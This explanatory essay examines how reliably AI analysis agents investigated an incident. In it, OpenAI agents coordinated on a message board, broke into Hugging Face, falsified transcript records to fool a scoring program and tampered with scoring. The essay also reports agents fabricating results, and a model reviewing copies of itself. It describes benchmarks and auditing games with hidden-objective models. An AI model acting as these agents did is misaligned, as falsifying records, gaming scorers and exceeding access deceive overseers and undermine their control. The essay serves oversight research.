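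The researchers then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It wrote that the first agent might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. This second review, from the same kind of model, was less accurate than the first, as can happen when models share errors. The researchers saw no sign that either agent had understated the deception on purpose.

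The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk as saying the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". The attacking agents' reasoning often persuaded it, and their private vocabulary, such as "poisoned" and "ResetNexus", confused it. An agent called itself poisoned if it had seen the answer to its task in a way it thought the scoring program would penalize. An analysis agent that adopts this vocabulary can end up describing an attack in the attackers' own terms.

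The choice of model increased the risk of deception. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those copies had knowingly cooperated in out-of-bounds activity, so the researchers were using a model to report on other copies of itself. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have detected one. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, and that future investigators may not be able to assume the same.

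Agents can also mislead people about their own work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major AI developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Because this is a count of known cases and not a rate, a manager can't use it to estimate how often agents' reports of finished tasks are wrong. But the incidents are a good reason to check such reports against records that the agent could not edit.

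### How reliable the counts are

Many of the published findings are counts or percentages from automated searches. The table shows four for which Wijk and colleagues also describe a check or comparison.

| What the search looked for | Result | What else the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that considered alerting a human | 10 cases | Only 3 to 6 were real |
| Transcripts in which an agent had falsified records | 96 | The search had missed several others |
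| Agents with a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts | At least 20% | Earlier estimates with looser criteria gave about 50% |
| Messages sent when the scoring program read an answer | 351 | Most were probably false alarms |

False alarms are fairly easy to correct when there are only ten cases, because a person can read them all, but missed cases are harder to correct. The researchers report that no agent tried to alert a human. This important finding depends on the sensitivity of the search, which the methodology appendix does not give. If the search had a 70% chance of catching each real attempt, it would have missed a single attempt 30% of the time, and both of two independent attempts 9% of the time.

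The researchers could have measured this with known-answer items, by inserting a few dozen invented attempts to alert a human into copies of the transcripts. This would have taken time they didn't have, but even a rough test would have given readers some idea of how far to trust the finding.

The 20% and 50% figures also differ because the search seems to have used a narrow definition of interest in tampering, while the earlier estimates included some other ways of interfering with the scoring program. Both figures may be right under their own definitions. Someone who read only the 20% figure in a news story would not know how much it depended on the wording of an instruction to a model.

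An analysis agent divided the agents' projects into 56 kinds, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages among them. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring program directly, so they merged the two groups in their charts. This lost some detail but avoided showing a distinction that the model couldn't make reliably.

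They tested one part of the analysis much more thoroughly. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team used a script to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times one at a time and estimated each from the times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without a clock.

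OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The script had read ten of these times directly from a clock, and those were accurate to within seconds. It had estimated the other ten, which were accurate to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but OpenAI's times came from outside the analysis, so they were an independent check on the method.

### How the findings changed with more data

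OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice. They revised the report substantially after each return visit.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too unsure of the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | A better grasp of the messages and the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated the coordination was |
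| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A fairly complete account, including falsified records and a leading coordinator |

OpenAI assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of those.

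OpenAI looked more carefully and found the writers of six. It also ran a larger test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some misses, it estimated that the researchers' data contained roughly 30% of the activity. The researchers had already warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events.

For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers drew another 100 random messages, and this time the analysis agent identified the likely writer of 99. If its matches were right, the researchers could be 95% confident that the writers of no more than 4.7% of the messages were missing from the transcripts, which fits their estimate of well under 5%. They think the transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many have gaps or end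 early.

The fuller data changed the researchers' account of events as well as their figures. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage in some large project, but learned on the last visit that it was the name of an agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Greenblatt writes that the team also first learned about the falsified records and the overall structure of the agents' projects on this visit, and didn't understand many of these things reasonably well until the visit's final day.

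A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have described them all accurately and still left out much of what the researchers now consider central. The random sample of messages revealed what was missing because it came from the message board, a second source that OpenAI had not filtered for signs of the break-in.

### Falsified and missing records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that the agents themselves had falsified. They did this to deceive the scoring program, which they expected to read the transcripts. An analysis agent that correctly summarised one of these passages would therefore have given a false account of what happened.

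All the falsified passages that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they acknowledge that a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Their best argument against a large hidden problem is that they would expect it to include some cases subtler than these tests but still detectable. This argument is reasonable, but it relies partly on the same searches that had already missed some of the obvious tests.

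An earlier search for deception missed these falsified records. The researchers found them by following up on that search's results, and then designed a new search specifically for tampering. This problem is common when people delegate reading to a model, because the model looks for what its instructions describe, and the people writing the instructions may not yet know what to describe.

The message board was also an imperfect source, because agents could have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then they had administrator access to the system it ran on, which would have made it fairly easy to delete or edit messages. The researchers saw failed attempts to do this but no successful ones, and they think it unlikely that agents had made important changes, though they had no transcripts from the week before the copy was made to check.

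### What the public can check

A reader with only the published report can still check it for contradictions, and there are a few small ones. The breakdown of the 100 random messages adds up to 101. One message came from an automatic script that kept running after its agent's transcript ended, so it may have been counted under two headings. The summary gives 8 July as the start of the ExploitGym runs, but a later passage and a footnote give 7 July.

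One table lists 63,363 "semantic messages", defined as messages in any content category. But the five non-file message categories add up to 70,288 for the same period. The lower figure matches the total without automated logs and coordination messages, so the count is probably right and the definition wrong. The categories in the full breakdown of the message board do add up to the total stated elsewhere, 1,200,597 entries.

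None of these slips affects a conclusion. They are what one would expect from people revising a 91-page document on a tight schedule, and they provide little evidence about whether the analysis agents read the transcripts correctly.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 in the original words. They paraphrased some of the others, marking every paraphrase with curly brackets and also marking phrases within it whose meaning they weren't sure of. Readers can therefore tell what an agent wrote from what the researchers thought it meant, but they still can't see what came before or after each passage.

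OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but its agreement with the outside investigation is weak confirmation. OpenAI had supplied the data for that investigation and drew partly on it for its own account. The outside researchers also relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. Hugging Face's records are a more useful comparison because they come from the company under attack. Its account and the transcripts agree, for example, that the agents lost access on 13 July.

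### The defence and the criticism

Wijk and colleagues defend their use of models by saying that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without them in the time available. The reading-time estimate above supports this. They also think that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. Giving the agents better instructions only partly solved these problems.

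With more time, the three people could have read the rest of the analysis, tested the searches on known answers and checked a few hundred claims drawn at random, though they still could not have read all the transcripts. OpenAI controlled the time and the data, so the criticism of the access terms directly affects how far a reader can trust the findings.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions and excluded everything else, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI set the dates, and the researchers could study the logs only in its offices. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. According to The Decoder, METR had called shortly before for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training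 data.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that AI companies could give inspectors the kind of access they get to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Buck Shlegeris said that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably matters more. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, so he isn't an outside critic, but he also had little reason to disparage the investigation.

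OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. The researchers praised OpenAI for sharing more data than it had first planned. METR took no payment beyond the free credits.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In a footnote, they admit that awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful because a change of emphasis leaves every claim accurate, and readers can't detect it from the text.

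In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will still control much of what the assessors see and, in some cases, which employees they may talk to. The magazine's parent company and The New York Times are both suing OpenAI over copyright, and the Indian Express article includes the Times' disclosure of its lawsuit.

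Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cover cases where readers can't see the evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without its evidence, but they should at least be able to learn that the evidence is missing.

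### A benchmark for AI investigators

MessageBoardAuditBench, a test released in September 2026, measures how well models can do this kind of investigation on their own. It uses a different case, in which OpenAI agents left messages for one another on an obscure German wiki. Human researchers had published both the logs and a report on them. The test includes 38 findings from that report, after two others were dropped because the logs alone could not support them.

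Twelve models each received the logs and had to work out what had happened, without web access, and write a report of up to 3,000 words. Each model made three attempts at each time limit (10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours). Claude Fable 5.1 graded the reports by comparing them with the human-written report. Coverage of the 38 findings made up 70% of the score, and the other 30% depended on how well the opening summary conveyed the main story.

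Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, although several of its runs, including all three with a two-hour limit, switched partway to an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, came next with 48.6% at two hours, up from 29% at ten minutes and 38.8% at thirty. Some other models did slightly worse with two hours than with thirty minutes.

These scores mainly measure omissions. As the developers describe the scoring, no points are deducted for false claims. Suppose two reports cover 19 of the 38 findings equally well, but one also contains ten invented events. Both would receive the same coverage score. The inventions would affect the second report only by taking up space and through any harm to its summary score. A company that used this benchmark to choose an analysis agent would learn which model finds more, but not which model's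 claims are more reliable.

The evidence for the grader is also limited. The developers scored one report by hand, and Fable 5.1's scores were within 0.1 of theirs in 26 of 30 cases (87%). But they had seen its scores first and made adjustments where they disagreed, so the result probably overstates the agreement. Even in a blind test, 26 of 30 would be consistent with a true agreement rate between 69% and 96%.

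A difference of 0.1 also matters more than it seems to. The grader gives each finding a score *s* between 0 and 1, which the developers convert to

max(2*s* − 1, 0).

The conversion gives no credit for weak matches and doubles any difference between scores above 0.5, so findings scored 0.6 and 0.7 count as 0.2 and 0.4. The check on the summaries was better. The developers graded 36 of them before seeing the grader's scores, and where they clearly preferred one summary to another, Fable 5.1 ranked the two the same way 91% of the time.

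Some omissions came from poor selection. When the developers asked for a longer, 5,000-word report, GPT-6 Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings, the largest gain of any model they tested this way. It had apparently been able to find those facts but had left them out of the short version. An investigator could recover some of them by asking for a longer report, but would then have more to read.

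OpenAI's models were also much less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company's internal work. When the developers altered the logs so that the agents seemed to be Anthropic's, OpenAI's models were still less likely to make the connection, and the developers found no statistically significant evidence that models were protecting their own maker. Whatever the cause, someone who used only OpenAI models might never have seen the correct explanation in a report, which is a practical reason to have models from more than one company analyse the same logs.

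The benchmark gives models a fixed set of logs, so it doesn't test whether they notice when most of the relevant data is missing, or whether they ask for more. This turned out to be the hardest part of the Hugging Face case.

### Investigations with a planted answer

A benchmark based on a human report can't credit a true finding that the humans missed. Blind auditing games avoid this problem because one team builds a flaw into a model and therefore knows what the investigators should find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would reward. Four teams that did not know the goal investigated the model.

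Three of the four teams found it. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. One team's failure can't show how much the access mattered, but it fits the general pattern that investigators with less data find less.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. Different attempts evidently turned up different clues. Most single reports were wrong or incomplete, and a reader who had only one of them and didn't know the answer would have had no simple way to tell whether it was correct.

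*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, none of which the models disclose when asked. It found that tools which worked well in separate tests did not always help an AI investigator that had to decide how to use them. Finished reports therefore need to be tested themselves, even when the search tool an agent used to write them has tested well.
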